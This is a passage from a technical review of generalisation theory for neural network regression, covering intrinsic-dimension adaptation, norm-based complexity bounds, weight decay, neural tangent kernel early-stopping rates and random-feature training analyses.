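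If the standard deviations fall only as a power, i^(-ω), the effective dimension is of order n^κ with κ = (1 + 1/ω)/ω. At a million examples, this is about 32,000 for ω = 2 and 28 for ω = 5. Even for ω = 5, the bound gets worse with more data, because the effective dimension grows faster than log n. With β = 2 and ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate expression n^(-4/(4+n^κ)) rises from 0.05 at a thousand examples to 0.17 at a million. This must be a weakness of the bound, since an estimator can always discard surplus data.

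### Older methods adapt too

Several older methods also adapt to intrinsic dimension, so none of these results explains why a network should predict better than they do. The simplest is k-nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the response at x by averaging the responses of the k training inputs closest to x. Kpotufe (2011) proves in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* that this method adapts to intrinsic dimension when the regression function is Lipschitz.

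The reason is easy to see. Averaging k responses leaves a noise variance of about 1/k. If f0 is Lipschitz, the squared error from using neighbours instead of x itself is about r², where r is the distance to the k-th neighbour. On a d_M-dimensional set, a ball of radius r holds a fraction of the inputs proportional to r^d_M, so r is about (k/n)^(1/d_M). The total error is therefore about

1/k + (k/n)^(2/d_M),

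which is smallest when k is about n^(2/(2+d_M)). The error is then of order n^(-2/(2+d_M)), the same rate that networks attain for β = 1. The distances between the inputs reflect the intrinsic dimension automatically, so nobody has to find the manifold or construct charts.

Kpotufe also gives a rule for choosing k without knowing d_M. It increases k until the squared distance to the k-th neighbour is about as large as the estimate's variance due to noise, which is approximated by a multiple of 1/k. The rule chooses k separately at each x, so it works even when the dimension of the data varies from place to place. A matching lower bound holds for every input distribution, not just the worst one, in which the probability of a ball of radius r grows like r^d_M everywhere. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) shows that intrinsic dimension also governs the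 method's largest error on a manifold.

Local polynomial regression fits a low-degree polynomial to the data around each x. Bickel and Li proved in 2007 that its local linear version attains the rate n^(-4/(4+d_M)) on a manifold when f0 has two derivatives. For d_M = 30, halving the error at this rate takes about 360 times as much data. The table lists results for networks alongside those that Chen and colleagues and Nakada and Imaizumi cite for older methods.

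| Method | Smoothness covered | Condition on the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (Kpotufe) | β = 1 | Probability of a ball grows regularly with its radius |
| Kernel smoothing (Kpotufe and Garg, 2013) | β ≤ 1 | The same |
| Local linear regression (Bickel and Li, 2007) | β = 2 | Manifold |
| Gaussian process regression (Yang and Dunson, 2016) | β = 2 | Manifold |
| ReLU networks | every β > 0 | Manifold, or low Minkowski dimension |

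Linear estimators converge more slowly than networks on functions with jumps, but they match networks' rates here. Kpotufe's rule uses only distances between inputs, so it gives a linear estimator. The convex-hull argument against linear estimators does not apply, because the average of two β-smooth functions on a manifold is also β-smooth.

The network theorems again set the network's size using unknown quantities, here β and the intrinsic dimension, which is a disadvantage compared with some older methods. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, contrast this with nearest neighbours, whose radius adjusts automatically, and propose combining the two. For each new input x, they train a small network on only the k nearest neighbours of x. With k chosen from the data, the error at x adapts to both the local smoothness α ≤ 1 and the local dimension,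 at the rate n^(-2α/(2α+d_M)) up to logarithms. Kpotufe and Garg's kernel smoother already had this rate, so the theorem does not show that using networks improves it.

In their opening experiment, Banerjee and Sarkar use 1,000 examples to fit a one-variable function that oscillates rapidly near zero. The median error was 0.003 for the local networks and 0.023 for a single network trained on all the data. However, the single network had only 16 hidden units, so its fitted curve had at most 17 straight pieces, too few to follow the function's 20 oscillations. They argue that a larger network would overfit the smooth part instead.

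### What networks might add

Networks may have an advantage when the regression function is smoother. The results cited for older methods stop at β = 2, whereas a network can benefit from any β. If β were 5 and d_M were 30, halving the error would take only 16 times as much data. Nearest-neighbour averages cannot exploit the extra smoothness because they ignore slopes and curvature. Local polynomials of higher degree might, and their limit of β = 2 may only reflect which cases people have worked out.

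Nakada and Imaizumi instead stress that networks can handle rougher sets of inputs, but nearest neighbours can too if the error is averaged over the inputs. The guarantees for nearest neighbours require the probability of a ball to grow regularly with its radius, which is more restrictive than a low Minkowski dimension. They need that condition only to control the error at every individual point, whereas the excess risk is an average. Suppose N(ε) boxes of side ε cover the inputs. A box expected to contain fewer than k of the n training inputs has probability below k/n, so all such boxes together have probability at most N(ε)k/n. The k-th nearest neighbour is therefore seldom much further away than ε when N(ε)k/n is small. Summing over all scales gives an average squared distance to that neighbour of about (k/n)^(2/d_E) when d_E > 2, with no regularity condition. For Lipschitz functions,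 nearest neighbours thus attain the same average rate as networks, even on fractals.

In a simulation by Nakada and Imaizumi, networks outperformed nearest neighbours and kernel smoothing when the inputs lay on a set that is not a smooth manifold. The inputs had five variables and an intrinsic dimension of two or four, and there were at most 300 examples. The paper suggests that the set's roughness contributed to the networks' success, but the target was also a sum of five one-variable functions, a structure that favours networks on any set of inputs. Repeating the comparison with the same target on a smooth manifold would separate the two explanations.

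The case for networks is stronger when low-dimensional inputs are combined with a structured target. Schmidt-Hieber considers inputs in which some variables lie on a manifold of dimension d_M while the others vary freely, and f0 does not depend on the free ones. A network can ignore the free variables, so it still needs only about ε^(-d_M/β) parameters, up to logarithms. With 70 free variables and d_M = 30, the inputs have an intrinsic dimension of 100. For β = 2, halving the error takes 360 times as much data for a network that uses this structure, and 2^26 (67 million) times as much for a method that adapts only to the dimension of the inputs. Nearest neighbours in particular would do badly, because the 70 irrelevant variables dominate the distances between inputs. The network's advantage here comes from the simplicity of f0, as in the theory of compositions.

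In one of two further experiments by Nakada and Imaizumi with trained networks, the inputs had 128 variables but lay on a sphere of dimension 4, 16, 64 or 100. The networks had roughly 50,000 parameters and were trained on at most 1,000 examples, so they were heavily overparameterised and outside the scope of the theorem. Even so, the error was lower on spheres of lower dimension, and it fell faster for dimensions 4 and 16 than for 64 and 100. Part of the difference may arise because the target varies less when the inputs have fewer ways to vary.

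The other experiment added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to images of handwritten digits, in up to 100 dimensions. Between 100 and 500 training images, the test error fell roughly like n^(-0.20) without noise and n^(-0.16) with noise in 100 dimensions. If β is 2, an exponent of 0.20 corresponds to an intrinsic dimension of 16, and adding 100 dimensions should have reduced the exponent to 0.03, far below the observed 0.16. The noise may have been too fine to matter at these sample sizes, as the effective Minkowski dimension would suggest, or training may have made the networks insensitive to it because it carried no information about the digit. Stronger noise would help to distinguish these explanations, since only networks insensitive to the noise should remain unaffected.

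## Bounds that hold with more parameters than data

The networks that Nakada and Imaizumi trained on spheres had at least 50 parameters per training example, and none of the bounds described so far gives a useful guarantee for them. The fast statistical term W²L²/n is vacuous at that size, and so is the slow bound. With a million examples and five layers, WL/√n is 0.5 at a width of 100 and 50 at a width of 10,000, where the network has about 500 million parameters.

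A parameter count treats a weight of 0.001 and a weight of 1,000 alike, although a function with small weights has much less power to fit noise. Linear functions are the simplest example. Let f(x) = w·x, where the vector of weights w has length at most M and every input has length at most B. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the outputs can line up with coin tosses sᵢ, and here it is

(1/n) E[max over w of w·Σ sᵢXᵢ] = (M/n) E‖Σ sᵢXᵢ‖ ≤ MB/√n.

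The last step holds because the random signs make the sum behave like a random walk, which ends up about B√n from its start after n steps of length B. The bound does not depend on the number of weights. With M = B = 1 and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.01, even if the function has a million weights. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) looked for a similar bound for deep networks in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*.

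### The norm product

Each bias counts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one of its units. The norm product K is the product of all the layers' norms, with any hidden layer's norm below 1 replaced by 1.

For example, |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) takes two hidden units. The hidden layer has norm 1 and the output layer has norm 2, so K = 2. Changing every input by at most δ changes a network's output by at most Kδ, so a small K rules out steep functions. It also rules out some gentle ones, such as |x|, whose slope never exceeds 1 in size. No network with K below 2 can compute |x|, according to a result cited by Jiao, Wang and Yang (2022) in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks*.

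Width by itself does not raise K. Duplicating every hidden unit and halving all the outgoing weights leaves both the function and the norm product unchanged. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a positive constant c and dividing the next layer's weights by c also preserves the function, because max(cx, 0) = c max(x, 0). The proof uses this rescaling to move all of K into the output layer, leaving every hidden layer with a norm of at most 1.

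### Peeling off the layers

The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden units, and the absolute weights add up to at most K. The output lines up best with the coin tosses when all of this weight is on the single unit that lines up best, so extra units do not help. The same reasoning applies to each layer below, so the proof can remove the layers one at a time, and the resulting bound does not depend on the width.

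Removing a layer also means removing its ReLU function, which costs a factor of 2. An earlier proof by Neyshabur and colleagues therefore ended with a factor of 2^L, about a million for 20 layers. Golowich and colleagues avoid this by working with exponentials. For any λ > 0 and any random quantity Z,

E[Z] ≤ (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)].

Taking Z to be the best achievable sum Σ sᵢf(Xᵢ), they peel the layers inside the exponential. The factors of 2 then accumulate inside the logarithm, where 2^L contributes only L log 2. At the end, only the d input variables and the constant input remain, and a standard bound for sums of coin tosses gives

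complexity ≤ (1/n) × [((L+1) log 2 + log(d+1))/λ + λK²n/2].

The best λ makes the two terms equal. The result is somewhat smaller than the bound in the 2026 review by Jiao and colleagues, which is

2K√(L + 2 + log(d+1))/√n.

With K = 10, L = 5, d = 10 and a million examples, the complexity is at most 0.061. If the responses and outputs lie between −b and b, the expected largest gap between R and Rₙ is at most 8b times the complexity. For b = 1, the expected largest gap is therefore at most 0.49, whether the width is 100 or ten million.

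The factor √L is mild, but K is the product of the layers' norms. If each of 50 layers has norm 2, K is about 10^15. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption of a bounded product "quite restrictive in practice". They also show that a bound based only on the norm of each layer cannot generally avoid the product.

Measuring each layer by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, can remove the √L. When the product of these norms is limited and the network does not shrink every input to almost nothing, some early layer must pass on little more than a single number. The network then behaves like a short network followed by a function of one variable. The resulting bound falls more slowly, like n^(-1/4) instead of n^(-1/2). *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines the original argument by combining two different norms of each layer.

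### A rate for every sufficiently large width

A small norm product limits the statistical error but makes approximation harder. Yarotsky's sawtooth construction computes x² to within a millionth using about 45 units, but Jiao and colleagues put its norm product at about 358. Their own construction uses k units in a single layer, each with a small output weight. Its norm product is 3 for every k, and its error is at most 1/(2k²), so it needs 725 units for the same accuracy. The norm-based bound does not increase with width, so the wide construction is better here.

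For a general β-smooth function they again join local polynomials on a grid. With m cells per side there are about m^d bumps, and each bump must fall from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/m, which takes weights of about m. The norm product is therefore of order m^(d+1), and the error is of order m^(-β). In terms of K, the error at every point is at most of order

K^(-β/(d+1)).

The depth can stay fixed, and the width must be at least of order K^((2d+β)/(2d+2)). Adding the squared approximation error to the statistical error gives a total of

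K^(-2β/(d+1)) + K/√n.

The two terms are equal when K = n^((d+1)/(2(d+1+2β))), and the excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is then of order

n^(-β/(d+1+2β)).

This version, from the 2026 review, is for bounded noise. The 2022 theorem covers Gaussian noise and has an extra factor of log n. With β = 2, d = 10 and a million examples, K and the minimum width are both about 158, ignoring constants. The width has no upper limit, so the theorem covers networks with arbitrarily many parameters.

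| Rate for β = 2, d = 10 | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product, any large width | 0.133 | 181 times as much |
| Parameter count, slow bound | 0.222 | 23 times as much |
| Minimax rate | 0.286 | 11 times as much |

So the bound allows any width but guarantees a much slower rate. Most of the slowdown may come from the approximation step. Jiao and colleagues prove that when d > 2β, networks with norm product K and fixed depth cannot approximate all β-smooth functions with an error below the order of K^(-2β/(d−2β)). For β = 2 and d = 10 this limit is K^(-2/3), while their construction achieves only K^(-2/11). If some construction reached the limit, balancing its squared error K^(-4/3) against K/√n would give an exponent of 4/14 ≈ 0.286, which is the minimax exponent.

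The constants are also very large. For β = 2 and d = 10, the explicit formulas guarantee an approximation error below 1 only with at least 102 cells per side. With 102 cells per side, K is about 3.6 × 10^33, and the complexity bound stays above 1 until n reaches about 10^69.

### Weight decay in shallow networks

Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer and a penalty that practitioners really use. Their networks have the form

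f(x) = Σ vₖ max(wₖ·x − bₖ, 0) + a linear function of x.

Weight decay adds (λ/2) Σ (vₖ² + ‖wₖ‖²) to the training error. Multiplying wₖ and bₖ by a positive constant and dividing vₖ by it leaves the function unchanged, so the minimiser picks the scaling with the lowest penalty. Since

(vₖ² + ‖wₖ‖²)/2 ≥ |vₖ| × ‖wₖ‖,

with equality when |vₖ| = ‖wₖ‖, weight decay amounts to the penalty λ Σ |vₖ| ‖wₖ‖. For a unit with vₖ = 4 and ‖wₖ‖ = 1, the penalty at λ = 1 is 8.5, but rescaling both norms to 2 lowers it to 4.

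The strength of unit k is |vₖ| ‖wₖ‖. Splitting one unit into many weak copies would reduce a penalty on squared strengths, but it doesn't reduce a penalty on the strengths themselves. The latter penalty also tends to set many strengths to exactly zero, as in the lasso, the standard method for sparse linear regression. Parhi and Nowak show that some minimiser has at most n − d − 1 active units, however wide the network is. With 1,000 examples and ten variables, that allows 989 active units and about 12,000 parameters, so the network can still be overparameterised.

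A function's variation norm is the smallest total strength with which such networks can represent it, or approach it as the width grows. For a function of one variable this is the total change in slope, which is 2 for |x|. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes two other definitions that agree with this one up to linear functions.

A wide network with a small variation norm is always close to a narrow one. If we draw m units at random from a network with a billion units and variation norm M, with probabilities proportional to their strengths, and average them, the error is about M/√m, so 10,000 units are enough to come within about 0.01M. Choosing the units optimally reduces the error to order m^(-(d+3)/(2d)). For fixed M, coming within √r of every function in the class therefore takes about r^(-d/(d+3)) units. Up to logarithmic factors, this is also the order of H,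 the logarithm of the class's covering number.

The localised argument for squared loss, which compares f0 only with networks close to it, gives an excess risk r of order H/n. Solving r = r^(-d/(d+3))/n gives

r = n^(-(d+3)/(2d+3)).

Parhi and Nowak prove that a global minimiser attains this rate up to logarithmic factors and that no method can achieve a faster rate over functions with bounded variation norm. They derive a lower bound of n^(-3/(d+3)) for linear estimators on the same class.

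| Input variables d | Networks | Lower bound for linear estimators | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(-4/5) | n^(-3/4) | 2.4 and 2.5 times as much |
| 10 | n^(-13/23) | n^(-3/13) | 3.4 and 20 times as much |
| 100 | n^(-103/203) | n^(-3/103) | 3.9 and 22 billion times as much |

The networks avoid the curse of dimensionality because the class of target functions is restrictive. To belong to it, a function that varies in every direction generally needs about d + 1 derivatives, while one that varies in only one direction needs about two. For d = 1, locally adaptive splines and wavelet thresholding attain the same rate as networks.

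Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric regression using over-parameterized shallow ReLU neural networks*, study ordinary Hölder classes. For smoothness β below (d+3)/2, they let the limit on the variation norm grow with n. By combining a sharper approximation result with localisation, they reach the minimax rate n^(-2β/(2β+d)) up to logarithmic factors, with no upper limit on the width. In the example with β = 2 and d = 10, this closes the gap by raising the exponent from 0.133 to 0.286. At β = (d+3)/2, the rate equals Parhi and Nowak's n^(-(d+3)/(2d+3)). *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLUᵏ neural networks* (2023) also applies related approximation results to deep and convolutional networks.

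### Weight decay in deeper networks

Zhang and Wang study weight decay in parallel networks, which add up the outputs of many separate deep sub-networks. The rescaling argument extends to this case. Suppose that a sub-network has L layers whose Frobenius norms multiply to p. For a fixed p, the sum of their squares is smallest when all the norms are equal, and weight decay then amounts to a penalty of

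(λL/2) × p^(2/L)

for each sub-network. With two layers this is proportional to p, as in the shallow case. With four layers it is proportional to the square root of p, and with ten layers to the fifth root.

These roots make the penalty on a weak sub-network large relative to its strength. If one sub-network with p = 1 is split into 100 with p = 0.01 each, the sum of the terms p^(2/L) stays at 1 for two layers, but rises to 10 for four layers and about 40 for ten. Weight decay therefore favours a few strong sub-networks over many weak ones, and this preference grows with depth. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires the network to be sparse, whereas here the sparsity results from ordinary weight decay. But the penalty is not convex in the strengths when L exceeds 2, so the equivalence does not show that training would find the best set of sub-networks.

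### How norms grow with width in one experiment

The 2026 review by Jiao and colleagues includes a small experiment on how the norm product changes with width. They trained networks to solve a differential equation on a square, using 16,896 sample points and no noisy responses. The exact solution is smooth. The networks had two hidden layers and a smooth activation function, and the experiment covered eight widths with ten random starts for each. It imposed no limit on the norms.

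| Quantity | Width 16 | Width 512 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 337 | 264,705 | 785 times as many |
| Median norm product | – | – | 3.8 times as large |
| Median relative error | 1.34% | 0.10% | 13 times smaller |

The networks became overparameterised at a width of 128. The norm product grew far more slowly than the parameter count, which is what a norm-based explanation requires. But it did grow, so a bound proportional to K would have become 3.8 times worse while the actual error became 13 times smaller. Norms therefore explain why extra width did little harm in this experiment, but not why it helped. The result also comes from a single noiseless problem in two dimensions. (Experiments that compute such norms for trained classifiers have their own section.)

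### Norm budgets and noise

The theorems show that width need not hurt if the weights stay small, but not that training keeps them small. The rate for deep networks requires a norm budget of K = n^((d+1)/(2(d+1+2β))), which depends on the unknown smoothness β. It also assumes that the estimator minimises the empirical risk within that budget, and any optimisation error adds to the bound.

Adding a penalty λK to the training error is easier in practice than enforcing a budget. Jiao and colleagues prove that a penalty with λ of order n^(-1/2) achieves the same rate, but only for data without noise. The proof fails with noise because even a perfect fit to f0 has a training error of about σ². A network that fits the noise can lower its training error by that amount, so the proof only bounds its norm product K by about σ²/λ, or σ²√n. The resulting bound on the statistical term K/√n is about σ²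 and does not shrink as n grows. A sharper argument might avoid this problem, and Parhi and Nowak's result for shallow networks does allow noise.

The complexity bound also shows how large the norms must be for interpolation. Suppose that the noise is +σ or −σ with equal probability, so that ξᵢ = σsᵢ. If f fits every response exactly, then f(Xᵢ) − f0(Xᵢ) = σsᵢ, and the average of sᵢ(f(Xᵢ) − f0(Xᵢ)) is σ. The part with f0 averages to zero over the coin tosses, so the complexity of the class must be at least σ. This requires

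K ≥ σ√n/(2√(L + 2 + log(d+1))).

At fixed depth, fitting the noise exactly therefore requires a norm product that grows at least as fast as √n. The theorem's limit on the norm product grows more slowly, like n^0.37 for β = 2 and d = 10. Once n is large enough, a network that fits the noise exactly exceeds this limit, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

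## Theorems about networks trained by gradient descent

A theorem about a trained network bounds the excess risk of the network that a stated algorithm produces from random weights after a stated number of steps, so the bound contains no unknown optimisation error such as Schmidt-Hieber's Δ_n. Proving that training reaches a low empirical risk is not enough for this. Several groups proved around 2019 that gradient descent can bring a very wide network to a global minimum, but *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Kohler and Krzyżak that networks obtained in this way may generalise poorly. The proof therefore has to bound all three errors together for the network that training finds.

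### The kernel regime

Most such theorems rely on the fact that a very wide network hardly changes its features during training. A network with one hidden layer of W units shows why:

f(x) = (1/√W) Σ vₖ a(wₖ·x).

Here a is a smooth activation function whose first two derivatives never exceed 1 in size. The output weights vₖ stay fixed at +1 or −1, training changes only the vectors wₖ, and every input has length 1. The derivative of the output with respect to wₖ is vₖ a′(wₖ·x) x/√W. The squared length of the full gradient is the average of a′(wₖ·x)² over the units, which does not grow or shrink with the width. Moving the whole set of weights by a distance of about 1 can therefore change the output by about 1 at any width.

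That movement is spread across the W units, so each wₖ moves by only about 1/√W. With 10,000 units this is 0.01, whereas a vector of ten standard normal starting weights has a length of about 3. The features a(wₖ·x) barely change, and the output changes because thousands of tiny changes add up. The second derivatives are at most 1/√W in size and the units do not interact, so the error of a straight-line approximation is at most half the squared distance moved, divided by √W, which is 0.005 in this example.

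A wide network thus behaves like its linearisation at the starting weights θ(0):

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ(0)(x) + ∇f_θ(0)(x) · (θ − θ(0)).

This is a linear model whose fixed features are the derivatives ∇f_θ(0)(x). The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, is the dot product of these features at two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f_θ(0)(x) · ∇f_θ(0)(x′).

One step of gradient descent on half the average squared error, with step size η, changes the linearised prediction at x to

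f_(t+1)(x) = f_t(x) − (η/n) Σ (f_t(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ) K(x, Xᵢ).

Each training error changes the predictions at other inputs in proportion to the kernel. The kernel depends on the random starting weights but converges to a fixed function as the width grows.

### Why stopping early matters

The matrix with entries K(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)/n has n eigenvectors, each of which is a pattern of responses across the training set. If the network starts at zero, then after T steps it has fitted a fraction

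1 − (1 − ηλ)^T

of the part of the responses that follows a pattern with eigenvalue λ. With η = 1 and T = 100, it has fitted more than 99.99 per cent of a pattern with λ = 0.1 but only 1 per cent of one with λ = 0.0001. Patterns with large eigenvalues tend to vary slowly from input to input, while noise is spread over all n patterns. Stopping early therefore keeps most of a smooth signal and leaves out most of the noise. Training to the end would fit everything and give an interpolating kernel method.

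*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a theorem about a single fully connected network of any fixed depth. The inputs lie on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the responses lie between −1 and 1, and the activation function is smooth and bounded, like tanh. Training changes all the hidden layers but not the output weights.

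The theorem describes f0 by means of the infinitely wide network's kernel. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of that kernel under the input distribution, and let cᵢ be the coefficient of f0 on the i-th eigenfunction. There are two conditions:

- The source condition, with exponent r > 0, requires Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ^(2r) ≤ B². A larger r forces f0 to concentrate more strongly on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.
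- The capacity condition, with exponent γ between 0 and 1, requires Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ) to be at most a constant times λ^(−γ) for every λ > 0. The sum is roughly the number of eigenvalues above λ. The condition always holds with γ = 1.

The rate follows from a short calculation. Stopping after T steps fits the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues above about λ = 1/(ηT). By the source condition, the rest contribute at most B²λ^(2r) to the excess risk. There are about λ^(−γ) fitted eigenfunctions, and noise adds about σ²/n for each. The two contributions balance when λ is about n^(−1/(2r+γ)), so with a constant step size the stopping time is

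T = n^(1/(2r+γ)),

and the excess risk is of order

n^(−2r/(2r+γ)).

Zhou and colleagues prove that the trained network attains the fastest rate any method can achieve under these two conditions, up to a factor of log⁴ n, whenever 2r + γ > 1.

Their proof compares the network with its linearisation, the linearisation with gradient descent on the finite network's kernel, and that kernel with its infinite-width limit. For fixed depth, the squared differences are at most of order (ηT)³/W, (ηT)⁴/W and d(ηT)⁴/W, up to logarithms. The last of these must not exceed the target rate, which requires a width of order

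d × n^((2r+4)/(2r+γ)).

With r = 1/2 and γ = 1, which assumes nothing about how the eigenvalues decay, the rate is n^(−1/2), the stopping time is √n and the width is of order n^(5/2). For n = 10,000, training stops after about 100 steps, and the network needs 10^10 units per layer before counting the factors for input dimension, depth and logarithms. Two adjacent hidden layers would have 10^20 weights between them. Even so, the network does not interpolate. It has fitted at most about 100 of the 10,000 patterns, so it fits only about 1 per cent of the noise, and its training error stays close to σ².

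The theorem also requires a minimum sample size. For r = 1/2, γ = 1 and a 90 per cent guarantee, n must be at least 120 × 36⁴, about 200 million, which raises the width to about 6 × 10^20. Stochastic gradient descent attains the same rate but needs a width of order n³ in this case. Most of this width is probably needed only for the proof. For one hidden layer, Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier result by Nguyen and Mücke that needs only d⁵√n units in the same setting, which is 10^7 for ten variables and 10,000 examples. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with five input variables, networks followed the kernel's predictions more closely as the width grew from 64 to 512 units per layer.

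Depth matters less in this theorem than the title suggests. At initialisation, each unit in the last hidden layer is paired with another that has the same incoming weights and the opposite output weight, so the network's output is zero. Changing a weight in an earlier layer affects both units equally, and the effects cancel in the output. The derivatives with respect to all the earlier layers' weights are therefore zero at initialisation, and only the last hidden layer contributes to the kernel. To a first approximation, the theorem describes training one layer on top of random features.

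### What the kernel can and cannot learn quickly

For ReLU networks, r and γ can be restated in terms of ordinary smoothness. In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) consider inputs on a circle, where the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. The eigenvalue at frequency k is of order 1/k² at any network depth. About λ^(−1/2) frequencies then have eigenvalues above λ, so γ = 1/2, and a function with β derivatives has r = β/2. Substituting these values gives n^(−2β/(2β+1)), the classical rate for one variable, and extra layers change only the constant.

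On a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvalues fall like k^(−d). *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (Yang and Li, 2026) reports that Suh, Ko and Huo obtained the minimax rate n^(−d/(2d−1)) for trained deep ReLU networks in 2022, with uniform inputs and an f0 that satisfies the source condition with r = 1/2. This rate is faster than n^(−1/2) in every dimension, but the condition amounts to requiring that f0 have about d/2 derivatives, or about 1,536 for a function of 3,072 pixel values.

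The class that Zhou and colleagues consider is even more restrictive for activations such as tanh, whose kernels are infinitely smooth. With uniform inputs, the eigenvalues of such a kernel fall faster than any power of the frequency, so a target with only finitely many derivatives does not satisfy the source condition for any r > 0. The theorem gives the optimal rate over its own class, but not the Hölder rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

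Kernel gradient descent with a fixed stopping time is also a linear estimator, so it learns functions with jumps slowly. Ganguli and Constantinescu add a case in which depth should help, the sawtooth from Yarotsky's construction, which has 2^(L−1) teeth but takes only L small layers. They say the kernel needs on the order of 4^L examples to learn it. Since γ = 1/2, the calculation above suggests that about 2^L examples are enough if training stops at the best time, which is still exponential in L. Some method needs only a polynomial number for the whole class of similarly small deep networks. For L = 40, ignoring constants and logarithms, their polynomial bound gives about 370 million examples, while 2^40 is over a trillion.

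The polynomial guarantee in this comparison is for an exact empirical risk minimiser, so the comparison does not show an advantage for trained networks. Ganguli and Constantinescu note that gradient descent fails to fit the sawtooth even at moderate depth, so they used a different target in their experiment, a product of a few ±1 inputs. On that target, an ordinary two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's. On smooth targets, the kernel did as well as the network or better.

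### Networks that select from random features

Kohler and Krzyżak, with several co-authors, have analysed gradient descent for regression functions in Hölder classes without using the kernel's eigenvalues. They use parallel networks Σ cⱼgⱼ(x), where each gⱼ is a small deep network. The inner weights start at random values and the output weights cⱼ at zero.

In their 2026 review, Jiao and colleagues explain a ReLU version trained by projected gradient descent. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves the inner weights back to within distance 1 of their starting values and the output weights back within a limit on Σ|cⱼ|. If the inner weights are fixed, the empirical risk is a convex function of the output weights, as in linear regression, so it has no poor local minima. The proof shows that the trained network does almost as well on the sample as the network that approximation theory constructs,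 so it doesn't need the empirical risk minimiser.

For this to work, the random start must already contain a close copy of every small network in the hand-built construction. If a small network has 20 weights and each must land in a particular 1 per cent of its range, one random draw succeeds with probability 10^(−40), so the theorem needs an enormous number of draws. In the ReLU version, the depth of the small networks also grows like log n, so the number of small networks must grow faster than any power of n. The resulting rate is n^(−β/(2β+d)). Its exponent is half the minimax exponent because the proof uses the slow statistical bound. For β = 2 and d = 10, halving the error takes 128 times as much data, compared with 11 times at the minimax rate.

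Other papers in this series have improved the rate step by step:

| Paper | Target | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues (2024), one hidden layer | Fourier transform decays fast enough | n^(−1/2), up to a logarithm |
| Kohler and Krzyżak (2025) | β = 1/2 | close to n^(−1/(1+d)) |
| Kohler (2026) | general β | n^(−2β/(2β+d)+ε) for any ε > 0 |
| Kohler and colleagues (April 2026) | the same, with inputs on a manifold | n^(−2β/(2β+d_M)+ε) for any ε > 0 |
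| Kohler and colleagues (August 2026) | general β | n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithms |

The April paper also allows dependent observations, provided the dependence fades exponentially over time. The August paper, *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer, 2026), starts from one fully connected network with the logistic activation function, randomly deletes all but a fixed number of connections into each unit, and trains what is left. The step sizes add up to only about 1, so this is early stopping again.

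The network size and number of steps in that theorem are polynomial in n, but the polynomial has a very high degree. For β = 2 and two input variables, the width must exceed n^3082, and the error bound contains a factor of (log n)^19. The theorem also gives the rate for dimension d_M if the inputs lie near a manifold, but the permitted distance from the manifold shrinks as n grows. With β = 2, d_M = 30, a million examples and 3,072 input variables, that distance is about 10^(−56), so in practice the inputs must lie exactly on the manifold.

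The simulations in the August paper use a far smaller network, with 2,000 units in each of four layers and about 60,000 weights. The data have one input variable. The table gives median errors over 50 datasets at the higher of two noise levels.

| Method | 100 examples | 400 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly pruned network | 0.0086 | 0.0035 |
| Ordinary network, three hidden layers | 0.0136 | 0.0037 |
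| Ordinary network, five hidden layers | 0.0146 | 0.0039 |
| Smoothing spline | 0.0076 | 0.0033 |

The pruned network was thus heavily overparameterised but did not overfit badly, although the experimenters used held-out data to choose its stopping time and the range of its starting weights. The target has a jump at x = −0.5, so it does not satisfy the theorem's smoothness condition. The theory of exact minimisers predicts that networks will outperform splines on targets with jumps, but none of the trained networks did so at these sample sizes and this noise level.

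In their April paper, Kohler and colleagues remark that in this line of work "learning of inner weights of the deep network regression estimate is not important". The relevant inner weights stay near their random starting values, and training selects among them through the output weights. For Hölder classes this does not worsen the rate, since learned features could not improve on the minimax rate, but it requires an enormously wide network. Fixed random features are much less promising for composite targets, where the fast rates depend on finding the right intermediate quantities.

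### Training that learns features

The simplest target for which learned features help is a single-index model, f0(x) = h(w·x), which depends only on the input's component in one unknown direction w. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the network's output starts at zero, the first gradient step moves the hidden weights largely along the average of YᵢXᵢ. This average has expected value w times the mean slope of h, and random error adds a vector of length about √(d/n) if the responses are of order 1. With d = 100 variables and n = 10,000 examples, the error is about 0.1, so a single step can reveal the direction. A fixed kernel that treats all directions alike needs about d^k examples to learn a polynomial of degree k.

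*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) calculates the effect of one gradient descent step on a network with no activation function. In each layer, the step adds one new direction, aligned with the responses, to the computed similarities between inputs. This addition grows with the square of the step size and is larger in later layers, reaching 30 times its first-layer size in the fourth.

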